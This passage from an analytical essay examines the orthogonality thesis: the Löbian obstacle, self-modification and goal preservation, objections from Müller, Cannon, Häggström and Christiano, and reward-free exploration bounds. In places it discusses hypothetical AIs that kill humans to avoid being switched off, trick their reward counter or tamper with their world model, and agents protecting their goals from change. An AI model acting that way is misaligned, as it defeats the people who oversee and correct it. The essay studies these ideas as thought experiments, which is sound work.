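4. By Löb's theorem, whenever T proves "if T proves S, then S", T also proves S itself.
5. So T can endorse the successor's possible proof only if T already proves that burning down the workshop achieves the goal.

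The same is true of every other action the successor might take. The agent would need a separate proof for each, which defeats the purpose of building something smarter. If it instead used a T that could prove all of its own proofs sound, that T would prove every statement, including 0 = 1, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

Löb's theorem follows quickly from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S". Adding "S is false" to T as an axiom gives a larger system that can prove that T doesn't prove S. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because the larger system is consistent exactly when T doesn't prove S. By Gödel's result, the larger system must then be inconsistent. So "S is false" contradicts T, which means that T proves S.

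If you add the axiom "whatever T proves is true" to a system T, an agent using the resulting stronger system can trust a successor that uses T, but not one that uses the stronger system. An agent whose system was built by repeating this step ten times could approve ten generations of successors, but each would have a weaker logic than the last, which isn't much use to an agent that wants to improve itself.

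*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests allowing the second agent to think but not to act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The obstacle also arises outside AI. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they describe agents that reason about themselves in this way. The paper offers two logics that avoid the problem.

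The obstacle is less of a threat to the strong thesis than it might seem, because the steps above don't depend on what the goal is, and so the difficulty is the same for every goal. An agent devoted to human welfare would face it just as a paperclip maximiser would. So would people working for the aliens' payment, if they reasoned by proof and wanted to hand the job to a smarter successor. But until the obstacle is solved, there is no detailed account of how an agent of this kind could keep improving and be sure of keeping its goal.

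### Tiling without proof

Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would tile. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch some tiling theorems in *Understanding Trust*. In their terms, an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self when given the chance.

Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent acts as it would have wanted to commit itself to act before it learned which situation it was in. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100 only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses you $10.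 An ordinary agent would refuse at that point, so before the toss it would want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. An updateless agent would already pay, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

The simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the environment rewards only the agent's outward behaviour and ignores how it thinks. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy then behaves the same way without it and scores just as well, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But because this agent chooses everything in advance, it never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict.

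A more realistic theorem covers an agent that chooses one action at a time and knows only that its later choices will follow the same rule. This agent also never strictly prefers to modify itself, but the theorem requires strong assumptions. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one observation and can't set off further modifications. The agent must also value its future best choice at least as highly as if it already knew what that choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

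*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the chess-move assumption for agents that learn. The agent may misjudge its future choices, but if its average error shrinks towards zero, so does the average advantage it sees in modifying itself. The agent can guarantee this by trying every relevant combination of actions forever, though less and less often. Each modification still changes only one response, and the theorems don't yet cover a successor with a separate system of beliefs. According to working notes posted by abramdemski (2025), Demski has also tried to improve the theorems by letting different instances of an agent communicate. The first informal proof was wrong.

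All these theorems leave the utility function unspecified. Arbital made the same point about the work on tiling up to early 2017. The best designs at that time needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they evaluated. If that means 2^(2^n) steps, a statement of size 5 takes about 4 billion steps and one of size 10 takes about 10^308.

Practical designs, however, might favor some goals over others. According to Arbital, Christiano gives significant probability to only some tractable goals being able to survive reflection in powerful systems with limited computing. When such a system retrains parts of itself, it may be able to check the results properly only if its goals concern its own sensory data. Both paperclips and human welfare would then be unstable goals. This possibility seems a more serious problem for the strong thesis than Löb's theorem, because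 it would affect some goals more than others.

### Checking a proposed improvement

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that proposes changes to itself, which a program called the gate accepts or rejects. The paper proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. For any such gate, the proof constructs a new version of the system that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong.

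The proof works for almost any goal. It requires only that the score depend on what a program does, rather than on how its code is written, and that some program score higher than another. The proof doesn't apply to an agent that is indifferent to everything, because that agent can reject every change without missing an improvement. Other agents can also safely reject every change, but they will miss real improvements.

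If the length of each test and the number of proposals are limited, a gate can reliably find improvements, but only as measured by the limited test. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the test score rises every time while the true score falls. An agent could therefore refuse every honestly labelled pill and still serve its goal worse and worse.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise accepts that no system can fully certify its successor, and settles for approximate trust over a limited period. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the formal results on preserving goals are conditional and concern idealised agents. For systems built on language models, it is still an open question whether goals would persist through a long series of updates. So the argument from Gandhi's pill gives an agent a good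 reason to keep its goal, whatever it is, but doesn't show that a real agent could always keep it.

### Minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5

A sceptic can apply the defenders' arguments to false beliefs. There are a great many possible minds, so some of them must believe that 2 + 2 = 5. And someone who believes the sky is green won't want to start believing it is blue, because that would look like a mistake. If the arguments work as well for false beliefs as for strange goals, they prove too much.

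Arbital accepts the comparison for the argument from the number of possible minds and for a crude version of the argument from Hume, which says only that preferences have causes and that different causes would have produced different preferences. Both arguments would apply equally to beliefs about arithmetic. At most, they show that a mind with a given goal exists, though it may have serious defects.

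Wanting paperclips differs from believing that 2 + 2 = 5 when the agent has to plan. An agent with that belief will fill an order for five paperclips by putting two in a box and adding two more, so the order will be one short. It will make mistakes like this whatever it wants, and wanting paperclips doesn't cause any comparable mistakes. A designer can enter any suitable utility function into the formula for an intelligence engine, but nobody has a design that works well with any answer to 2 + 2.

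The green sky is a closer parallel, but it fails too. An agent that thinks the sky is probably green also knows that a camera could show whether it is green or blue, so it has a reason to look and to change its mind if necessary. A paperclip maximiser has no such reason to check a sensor and then want something else, because it wouldn't expect changing its goal to lead to more paperclips.

This reply assumes that no fact makes a final goal correct or incorrect in the way that the colour of the sky makes a belief about it true or false. People who believe in moral truths may disagree.

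### Circular preferences

Another objection is that some preferences plainly make an agent worse at getting things done. Suppose an agent prefers a pin to a paperclip, a staple to a pin, and a paperclip to a staple, and will pay a cent for any swap it prefers. It starts with a paperclip, swaps it for a pin, swaps the pin for a staple, and swaps the staple for a paperclip. It is back where it started, but three cents poorer. Anyone can repeat this until the agent has no money left. If any preferences can go with any level of intelligence, a superintelligence could apparently have these preferences and lose all its money to someone far less intelligent.

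The strong thesis avoids this problem because it is about goals that score outcomes. No scores fit these circular preferences, since the pin would have to score higher than the paperclip, the paperclip higher than the staple, and the staple higher than the pin. The aliens couldn't pay people to satisfy these preferences either, because no outcome is best.

So the thesis doesn't cover everything that people might call a goal, but the restriction is fairly mild. A utility function could score the whole history of swaps instead of the final object. An agent that enjoyed swapping things in this order would be spending three cents on something it wanted, and it wouldn't be bad at pursuing its goal even though it might end up poor.

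### Would a mind that understood morality be moved by it?

Moral internalism is the view that moral judgement is tied to motivation. According to Arbital, most modern internalists mean that when I call something right, part of what I am claiming is that it motivates *me*. This is compatible with the strong thesis. The version that conflicts with the thesis is what Arbital calls "universalist moral internalism", the view that what is right must, by definition, motivate *any* mind that understands it. This version would support many people's expectation that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would come to understand morality and then stop.

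Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a related objection without relying on a definition of "right". They object to the argument that AI could wipe out humanity because a superintelligence would be beyond human control and could have any goal. They think this argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim about control concerns general intelligence, like that of humans but greater. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. An agent with general intelligence could also reflect on its ends and revise them, as people do.

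Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. Defenders of the standard argument expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but apparently not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. If the program can think beyond the game about its power supply, they ask why it can't also think about whether winning matters.

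Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, which is roughly what Bostrom means by "intelligence", so they object mainly to how people use the thesis. But if an agent couldn't become a superb planner without also becoming an agent that revises its final goals, that would count against the strong thesis.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could think about whether its goal was a good one. But an agent that can consider a claim can't necessarily conclude that the claim is true. A clever agent can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but is too clever to conclude that it is. Similarly, a program that cares only about winning at Go could consider the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "negative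 utility" means fewer wins at Go, the claim is false. If it means less pleasure and more suffering, the program can agree and carry on, because it cares only about winning. To prefer another goal, it would need a standard for comparing goals, and its only standard is the number of wins.

This answers the charge of arbitrariness fairly well, but it depends on the program's goal being fixed. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't work out that preserving ecosystems was a worthier goal, and switch. Häggström replied that an AI that did so would never have been a true paperclip maximiser. Its goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". He now admits that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that such minds can have stable final goals. The same reply could also be given for *any* change of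 goal, so it can't be evidence that goals are stable.

Häggström thinks the objection from morality succeeds only if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three conditions, and Häggström doubts that they all hold.

Müller and Cannon reply to this sort of doubt by pointing out that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Häggström suspects that people change their goals partly because they are unclear about their final goals. In any case, the human example shows only that *some* minds are moved by reflection, whereas universalist internalism requires that *all* possible minds would be, so one possible exception would refute it.

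The strong thesis is more vulnerable than the weak one here, because whatever kept a mind unmoved by morality might also make it worse at other things. To show this, a critic would need to identify something other than acting morally that such a mind would do badly. Müller and Cannon suggest that understanding a world full of people may require understanding ethical reflection. But an agent could presumably predict how people reflect without being moved by the same considerations.

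Armstrong suggested to Häggström an intermediate possibility between the two extremes, in which reflection might lead every superintelligence to one of several stable goals, depending on where it started. The strong thesis would then be false for all other goals, even if none of the stable goals were related to morality.

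## Which goals count as tractable?

Both forms of the thesis cover only tractable goals. The restriction is reasonable, since nobody expects an agent to be good at something impossible. But it also means that if someone found a goal no intelligent agent could keep, a defender could call that goal intractable and say the thesis never covered it. Whether that defense works depends on what makes the goal hard.

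### Stating, scoring and searching

A goal can be hard to state, hard to score or hard to achieve. Stating a goal means putting it in a form the agent can use, which is hard to do for the diamond maximiser's goal. Scoring it means working out how well an outcome meets the goal. Achieving it means finding a policy that leads to outcomes with high scores.

Some goals are too long to state. In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong excludes any goal that would take five planets' worth of material to describe. An agent can sometimes get around this by pointing to a description, as Christiano suggests with the goal "I want whatever is written in the envelope over there", but someone still has to write the description. Bostrom adds that an agent might throw away part of its own utility function if storing that part took more resources than it was worth. An agent with detailed preferences about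 a situation that will almost certainly never arise would lose very little by forgetting them.

Scoring an option can take less work than finding one that scores well. Suppose an agent has six weights, of 13, 21, 34, 48, 59 and 72 grams, and wants a pile that weighs exactly 128 grams. Its utility function scores a pile 1 if it weighs 128 grams and 0 otherwise. Scoring a pile takes one sum: 13 + 48 + 72 = 133, so that pile scores 0. To find a pile that scores 1, the agent may have to try many of the 2^6 = 64 possible piles, because only 21 + 48 + 59 works.

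With 1,000 weights there are 2^1000 possible piles, a number with 302 digits. Clever methods can skip most of them, but if each weight is a number hundreds of digits long, no published method is fast for every set of weights, even though checking any one pile takes a single sum.

Computer scientists call this the subset-sum problem. A method that always solved it quickly would settle P versus NP, which is roughly the question of whether answers that are easy to check are always easy to find. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) describes the question as unsolved, although *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports speculation that AI models have made discoveries too dangerous to publish. If someone found a practical method, the goal about weights would become tractable for every agent, and the thesis would simply cover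 one more goal.

Suppose the aliens who pay for paperclips offered a million dollars for a pile of exactly the right weight. People would have to search the same piles, and wanting the money wouldn't help them find the right one. The goal itself is hard to achieve, so the difficulty doesn't count against the strong thesis.

Yudkowsky's own example of an intractable goal is much harder to pursue. The goal is to make the SHA512 hash of a digitised description of the universe's quantum state equal 0 as often as possible. SHA512 is a standard function that turns any digital file into a string of 512 bits, called a hash, and changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash. The goal can be stated in a sentence, but an agent inside the universe couldn't record the whole universe's state, so it couldn't score even one outcome. Even if it could, only about one state in 2^512 would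 have the right hash, and the agent would have no way to tell whether it was getting closer.

His other example is to make the number of apples on a table both odd and even. This goal is easy to state, and trivial to score because every outcome scores 0. No policy is better than any other, so an agent with only this goal has no reason to choose one action over another.

The thesis barely needs an exception for goals like these if you read it as Yudkowsky's comparison, which only requires the agent to do at least as well as the paid planners. The planners and an agent that wants the number of apples to be both odd and even all score 0, so the comparison holds. It also holds for the hash, where they would do equally badly. This version doesn't require a line between tractable and intractable goals.

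### Why the difficulty of keeping a goal is different

Yudkowsky counts only the search for external actions as part of a goal's own difficulty. This excludes two questions listed on Arbital: how the agent can make sure it keeps pursuing the goal, and what kind of successor would want to pursue it. If a goal makes either question especially hard to answer, that counts against the thesis.

Suppose people working for the aliens could make a million paperclips, but an equally powerful agent that wants paperclips for their own sake makes only 700,000 because it has to spend so much effort stopping itself from drifting towards other goals. Bending wire is no harder for this agent than for the people. A defender of the thesis can't excuse the missing 300,000 by calling the agent's goal partly intractable, because under Yudkowsky's rule "tractable" does not also mean "easy to keep".

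In practice the line is a little blurred, because building a successor is also an external action. If the aliens' offer lasted a thousand years, the paid planners would want machines to carry on the work, and they too would struggle if every machine that wanted paperclips soon stopped wanting them. But if a desire for money were easier to keep, they could build machines that wanted money and pay them for paperclips. The planners would then do better than the agent that wants paperclips for their own sake, and the strong thesis would be false. If all goals were equally hard to keep, as the Löbian obstacle suggests for agents that reason by proof, paying machines would give the planners no advantage.

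So the rule keeps the thesis from being true by definition, at least for goals about the outside world. Goals about the agent itself are less straightforward.

### Stupidity, Gödel and phlogiston

Armstrong writes that the orthogonality thesis, "taken literally, is false". One of his examples is an agent whose goal is to be an idiot, which is similar to Bostrom's example of a mind that wants to be stupid. Armstrong finds it hard to see how such an agent could have become clever. An agent can also have this goal indirectly, for example because it wants to impress people who want it to be an idiot.

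An agent that wants to be stupid is a problem for anyone who claims that every goal can go with high intelligence indefinitely. It is less of a problem for Yudkowsky's comparison, because such an agent can become stupid at least as effectively as someone paid to do it. Bostrom mentions a similar case, an agent whose final goal is to become the type of agent that is motivated by compassion. If it succeeds, it changes its own goal, but only because doing so achieves its original goal.

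Armstrong's other example comes from logic. A system of axioms and rules has a Gödel statement, which amounts to the claim "this system does not prove this statement". If the system proved the statement, the statement would be false. So a system that proves only truths can't prove its own Gödel statement, which is therefore true. An agent that reasons within such a system might want to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it could become. That being can't prove the statement, and neither can the present agent if the being can prove everything the agent can. If the agent becomes more intelligent, the goal refers to a still more intelligent version, with a new Gödel statement.

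Someone else might be able to prove the statement by using a stronger system, but the agent itself still couldn't, even if paid. As with the apples, the paid agent and the agent that really wants this goal are equally unable to achieve it.

Armstrong excludes all goals that refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence, along with goals too complex to describe or check. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any of the remaining goals.

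A stranger goal is to fill the universe with paperclips while believing that 4 is prime. This goal is easy to state, but 4 is 2 × 2, and an agent that really believed 4 was prime might conclude that four boxes can't form two rows of two. The agent could keep the belief separate from the rest of its thinking, but then it might not really believe it. It could also build a second agent with normal arithmetic to make the paperclips, unless the goal requires the maker of the paperclips to hold the belief. People hired by aliens to make paperclips would have the same trouble if the aliens paid only those who really believed that 4 is prime. It is hard to tell whether a powerful mind could have this goal, but most of the difficulty comes from the required belief.

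Yudkowsky excludes goals that require the agent to think in a particular way as well as achieve a result. His example is to make paperclips "for some terminal reason other than valuing paperclips". This goal does need an exception. People paid by the aliens to make paperclips satisfy it without trying, because they do it for the money. An agent with this final goal would have to find some other reason to make paperclips, and if it made them only to satisfy the goal, it is unclear whether that would count.

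Maximising phlogiston is a different sort of problem because phlogiston, a substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off, doesn't exist. A commenter on Arbital asked whether a powerful agent could have this goal and, if not, why paperclips were different. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't think the two cases had different answers, and pointed to the discussion of AIXI-atomic, an agent that assumes the world is made of indivisible atoms.

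An agent that was certain phlogiston didn't exist would be in the same position as the one with the apples. But suppose it gives a small probability p to the chemists' having been right after all. If S(π) is the amount of phlogiston it would expect to get from policy π in that case, then

EU(π) = p × S(π) + (1 − p) × 0 = p × S(π)

As long as the agent's actions don't affect p, p multiplies every policy's score by the same amount, so the best policy is the same whether p is a half or one in a trillion. The agent would know as much chemistry as anyone and would still act as if phlogiston might turn up. Humans would consider this a waste, but it isn't a failure of planning. This example also depends on the agent keeping the old meaning of "phlogiston" as it learns more, and whether it would do so is a separate question.

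### Does self-reference refute the thesis?

*Self reference breaks the orthogonality thesis*, a LessWrong post, argues that Armstrong's exception for goals about intelligence covers many more goals than it seems to. An agent playing chess can ignore its own existence, so the post accepts the thesis for games. But an agent that wants to change the physical world is part of that world, so its world model has to include the agent. According to the post, every goal about the world therefore refers to the agent's own machinery.

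The post describes the agent as two optimisers, one that keeps the world model accurate and one that searches for actions that score well. The search could get high scores by tampering with the world model so that it predicts wonderful results whatever happens. The world model could also manipulate the search by giving it false predictions. The post says the designer has to prevent tampering by adding "don't break the world model" to the utility function. If every powerful agent needs this addition, the goals such agents can have are partly constrained.

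Several commenters disagreed. One pointed out that an agent with a difficult goal already has a reason to want an accurate model of whatever affects that goal. The agent needs a fairly good model to start with, but it doesn't need accuracy as a second final goal.

Another commenter distinguished two utility functions. The first scores the number of paperclips *as counted by the agent's counting machinery*. A weak agent might satisfy it by making paperclips, and a stronger agent by tricking the counter. The stronger agent has done what its utility function rewarded, so the designer stated the wrong goal. The second function scores the number of real paperclips that the agent's *present* world model predicts. Suppose the agent can either make 100 paperclips or rig its model to report a million while making none. The present model predicts 100 real paperclips from the first plan and none from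 the second, so the agent makes paperclips. The commenter admitted that this function might still be missing something.

A third objection was that the post treats parts of an agent as agents. To deceive the search, a world model would have to keep an accurate picture of the world and choose which false picture to present. It would need its own world model and planner to do this, and each of those parts would need the same.

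These replies seem right, if incomplete. An accurate world model helps with almost any goal, and the people working for the aliens need one too, so the requirement isn't specific to agents that want paperclips.

A fourth commenter suggested that even an agent whose goal referred to its own mind could build a separate optimiser of unlimited intelligence to pursue that goal. An agent that wanted to be stupid for ever might first build a clever guardian to keep it that way. The post's writer answered that the two agents would still refer to each other, so the loop would remain. The writer also conceded that Arbital's definition might already allow for the exception, because self-reference makes a goal computationally intractable. Under Yudkowsky's rule, though, the goal would be intractable only if self-reference made it hard to find external actions. If self-reference only made the goal hard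 to keep, the goal would count against the thesis.

The mathematician Adrien Sicart also claims a disproof, in *Orthogonality thesis proof that strong form does not hold*. He claims that in some games, an agent with a certain final goal does worse than an equivalent agent for which the goal isn't final. Such a game is easy to invent. Suppose a guard scans everyone's mind, lets people who make paperclips for money work, and destroys the workshop of anyone who wants paperclips for their own sake. The people working for money make 1,000 paperclips, while the paperclip maximiser makes none.

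A commenter replied that the maximiser should then turn itself into the other kind of agent, since this would lead to more paperclips. Sicart answered that his result would still hold for agents that can never change their goals. The commenter thought it unfair to choose an agent that couldn't use the winning strategy, but Sicart thought a disproof had to show that such agents are handicapped.

Another reply was that the strong form holds when results depend only on an agent's actions, but that strange counterexamples are easy to find when results also depend on what is inside the agent. This seems the best answer. A different guard could destroy the workshop of everyone who works for money, and the maximiser would win. Games like these can make any goal a handicap, so they don't show that some goals are harder to plan for than others. Sicart replied that the strong form probably never holds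 in the environments that matter for AI. He may be right where rivals can read an agent's goals, but that argument concerns competition rather than the difficulty of planning.

### Christiano's restricted set of goals

Christiano suspects that perhaps only goals about sensory data can survive reflection in powerful agents with limited computing power. This suspicion is harder to set aside because it concerns ordinary goals. He doesn't think this is the most likely outcome, but he takes it seriously enough to object to some people on Arbital expressing 99% confidence in the thesis.

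In the comments there, he describes several ways it could happen. A powerful agent might contain many internal processes, some of which are good at spreading through the system whether or not they serve its overall goal. Keeping them under control could take constant effort. An agent that wanted only to survive and expand its influence might need less of this effort, because it could let its internal character change with competitive pressure.

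Another possibility is that the most useful learning methods work by increasing a signal the agent can sense. An agent can directly check whether a signal has gone up, but not whether there are more paperclips in a distant galaxy. To use such a method to make paperclips, it might have to spend a fixed share of its resources making sure the signal still tracked the number of paperclips. Christiano thinks these two possibilities may be different descriptions of the same problem.

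He also doubts that an agent can contain huge computations that have almost nothing to do with its goal. Perhaps even fairly small parts of an agent have to reflect its goal, in which case complicated goals would take at least slightly more work than simple ones. That would reduce efficiency but wouldn't limit which goals are possible.

Christiano thinks that most plausible failures of the orthogonality thesis would be bad news, although people who reject the thesis often hope that intelligent machines will turn out to be kind. He thinks human values are more likely than paperclips to be an intractable goal. For example, if only goals about sensory data were stable, nobody could build a powerful AI that stayed committed to human welfare.

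Christiano offers these as possibilities and doesn't prove any of them. More generally, he argues that nobody understands such systems well enough to be confident. The only robust argument he sees for the thesis is that agents with unlimited computing power can probably have any goal, but this argument doesn't address efficiency.

### Is the thesis trivial?

The list of exclusions now includes circular preferences, goals too long to describe, goals about the agent's own intelligence and goals that prescribe a way of thinking. The commenter who asked about phlogiston suspected that defenders would keep adding to it. The commenter thought the thesis was probably false if it covers every goal that our *current* understanding of intelligence doesn't exclude, because a better understanding would exclude more. If it covers whatever goals powerful agents can have, the commenter considered it a tautology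 that distracts people from finding out which goals those are.

The commenter compared the argument from the number of possible minds to arguing that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are infinitely many whole numbers. A theorem rules this out for every whole number. Similar theorems might show that agents above a certain level of intelligence can't have certain goals.

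Yudkowsky replied that excluding circular preferences doesn't affect anything he uses the thesis for, since a friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser should both still be possible. He also said that the later arguments for the thesis, such as the one from Gandhi's pill, don't support circular preferences. The commenter answered that the Gandhi argument shows only that agents will *try* to keep their goals, not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. An agent with circular preferences might protect them and stay weak because of them.

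*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related complaint that superintelligent agents' goals could be strongly correlated, as human goals are, even if nothing forces all such agents to have the same goals.

The thesis would be trivial if its defenders excluded every goal that caused trouble. Yudkowsky's version is less open to this charge because most of its exclusions cover goals that are impossible to achieve, fail to rank outcomes, or concern the agent's own thinking. Goals about paperclips, diamonds and human welfare don't fall into these categories. If Christiano's suspicion proved correct and no powerful agent with limited computing could keep such goals, Yudkowsky's rule would require a defender to admit that the thesis was false rather than exclude those goals too.

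## What does it cost to be ready for any goal?

An agent that can take on any goal has to keep knowledge and abilities that its present goal may never need. Millidge argues that separable agents, whose goals can be swapped while they run, therefore require a lot of resources. According to Millidge, full separation is inefficient for an agent meant for one task or a few similar ones, which is why people so often build agents without it.

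### Planning afresh or storing the answers

Suppose a warehouse robot can move in four directions and looks ten moves ahead. It has 4^10, or about a million, possible sequences of moves. If it compares them all, each move takes about a million comparisons. More efficient planning algorithms skip most of the sequences, but they still have to search again before each move.

The robot could instead plan once and store the answers, which researchers call amortisation. It could store a policy, which lists one move for every position in the warehouse. In a warehouse with 1,000 positions, the policy has 1,000 entries, and the robot looks up one per move. Or it could store a value function, which gives the score the robot can expect to collect from each position onwards. The robot then compares the neighbouring positions and moves to the one with the highest value.

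A stored value function and a stored policy both depend on the goal. Suppose a robot works in a corridor of five rooms, with clips in room 5 and staples in room 1. If reaching the clips earns 10 points and each move subtracts 1, the value function for rooms 1 to 5 is 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and the stored policy is to go right. If someone then tells the robot to fetch staples, it can go left using the same map if it plans afresh, but if it relies on stored answers, it still goes right until it gets new ones.

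Many systems trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning to collect reward by trial and error, have only stored answers. Millidge points out that they can be even more specialised, because a system that learns everything from one reward may never learn facts that don't affect that reward. The clip robot, for example, might not know what is in room 1. Adding a planner later wouldn't help it fetch staples, because it would still lack that information.

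Millidge therefore treats full separation as one end of a range. Humans and trained networks lie somewhere along it and can switch goals to some extent. For Millidge, the important question is how steeply the resources an agent needs rise with its flexibility, since the answer could determine whether the future contains a few general systems or many narrow ones.

Millidge derives the trade-off from the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. But that average includes problems with no pattern at all, so it is a poor guide to how much an agent must give up to serve many goals in a single world, where different goals often depend on the same facts.

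### Exploring without a goal

A branch of reinforcement learning gives a more exact answer. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, considered an agent that explores an unknown world without seeing any rewards. Afterwards someone gives it a reward function, and it has to produce a good policy without exploring any further. The cost is the number of episodes, or separate runs through the world, that it needs for exploring. Four quantities affect this number:

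- S is the number of states, meaning the situations the world can be in.
- A is the number of actions available in each state.
- H is the number of steps in an episode.
- ε is the permitted shortfall, or how far the policy's expected total reward may fall below the best possible.

The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so the total is at most H. If the agent knows the reward function from the start, the number of episodes it needs grows as SAH²/ε². If it is given the reward function only after exploring, and this could be any function, the number grows at least as fast as S²AH²/ε², which is S times as large.

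With 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a permitted shortfall of 0.1, the formula for a known reward gives 20 × 4 × 100 / 0.01 = 800,000, and the formula for an unknown reward gives 16 million. Doubling the number of states doubles the first figure to 1.6 million and quadruples the second to 64 million. These figures show how the number of episodes needed grows in each case, but they aren't actual episode counts because the formulas leave out constants and logarithms.

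To see where the extra factor comes from, imagine a machine with several buttons. Each button drops one of n kinds of part at random, and all kinds are about equally common. If the agent knows how much each part is worth, it only has to estimate the average value of pressing each button. After N presses of a button, the error in that button's estimate is about 1/√N, however many kinds of part there are.

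If someone sets the values afterwards, they might happen to reward exactly the parts whose frequency the agent has overestimated. The small errors then add up to about √(n/N), so the agent needs about n times as many presses for the same accuracy. Jin and colleagues' proof uses a world with many such machines, and the agent has to learn about all of them because the later reward could make any of them important.

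Their exploration method prepares an agent for any goal by having it practise reaching each state in turn, as if only that state carried a reward. The agent then explores with a random mixture of the policies it has learned and uses the results to estimate a world model. It can neglect states that no policy is likely to reach, since they hardly affect the total reward for any goal. Once the world model is accurate enough, a standard planner can use it to find a good policy for any given reward function, so the method yields an intelligence engine that real computers can run, at least in small worlds.

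The method needs about S²AH⁵/ε² episodes, and later work closed the gap between this and the minimum. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved that the minimum is S²AH³/ε² when the world's rules can differ from step to step, which matches the best known algorithms. A single known reward requires SAH³/ε² episodes, so preparing for any reward still multiplies the number by S. The length of the plan seems to matter much less than the size of the world. When the rules stay the same and the total reward is at most 1, *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and Ji, 2020) gives an algorithm that needs only about S²A/ε² episodes, a number that grows logarithmically with H.

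A complete world model also takes more memory than a single policy. With 20 states and 4 actions, the model has 20 × 4 × 20 = 1,600 probabilities, one for each combination of starting state, action and next state. A policy for ten steps has 20 × 10 = 200 entries. Millidge has roughly this extra storage in mind.

### A list of goals is much cheaper

Few people would want an agent that could pursue any goal at all. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020) showed in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that when an agent only has to serve a list of N goals, the amount of exploration it needs can grow as log N rather than in proportion to N, because the same exploration helps with every goal on the list. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) reduced the total to about SAH³/ε² in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, for lists that aren't exponentially long. This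 is about as much exploration as a single known goal requires, although their result holds only when ε is very small.

In *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Zhang (2026) removed that condition for an agent that has the whole list of goals before it explores. Their algorithm needs about SAH³ log M/ε² episodes for M goals. They also give a lower limit on the number of episodes, which grows with log M or with S, whichever is smaller. When the list is so long that log M exceeds S, the agent may as well prepare for every possible goal.

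The table applies this rule to a small world and a large one, using natural logarithms and again ignoring constants. Each entry is the approximate cost as a multiple of the cost of one goal.

| Goals to serve | World with 20 states | World with 1,000,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 7 |
| 1,000,000 | 14 | 14 |
| Any goal | 20 | 1,000,000 |

In the large world, preparing for a million goals takes an agent about 14 times the resources of preparing for one, while preparing for every goal takes a million times as many. So Millidge is right that full generality can require prohibitive resources, but an agent could be very flexible without it. A commenter on Millidge's essay suggested that foundation models (large models trained on broad data) have this kind of limited flexibility, since they are good at pursuing any goal a human would plausibly have.

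Even the factor of S depends on the assumption that the agent can't use what it learns about one state to predict another. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies worlds in which d known features determine what each action leads to. A world with a million states might have only ten such features. The amount of experience the agent needs grows as d² whether or not it knows the reward in advance, so in the worst case knowing the reward reduces that amount at most by factors of H. But this result covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the same features. If the features left out the colour of the paperclips, the agent wouldn't be ready for a goal about colour.

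The agent also needs to receive the goal in full. Zhang, Ma and Singla considered agents that see only sampled rewards for the actions they took while exploring. No finite amount of exploration can prepare such an agent for an unlimited number of goals.

### Storing answers for many goals at once

Forward-backward representations, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021, are an attempt to store answers that aren't tied to one goal. They start from the fact that a policy's score depends on two separate things: how often the policy visits each state and how much reward each state carries.

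Suppose the warehouse robot has two policies for the next hour. The first would visit the clip room 6 times and never visit the staple room, while the second would visit the clip room once and the staple room 5 times. The policies score 6 and 1 if only clips count, 0 and 5 if only staples count, and 6 and 11 if a visit to the clip room is worth 1 and a visit to the staple room is worth 2. The robot can compare its policies for any of these goals without learning anything new.

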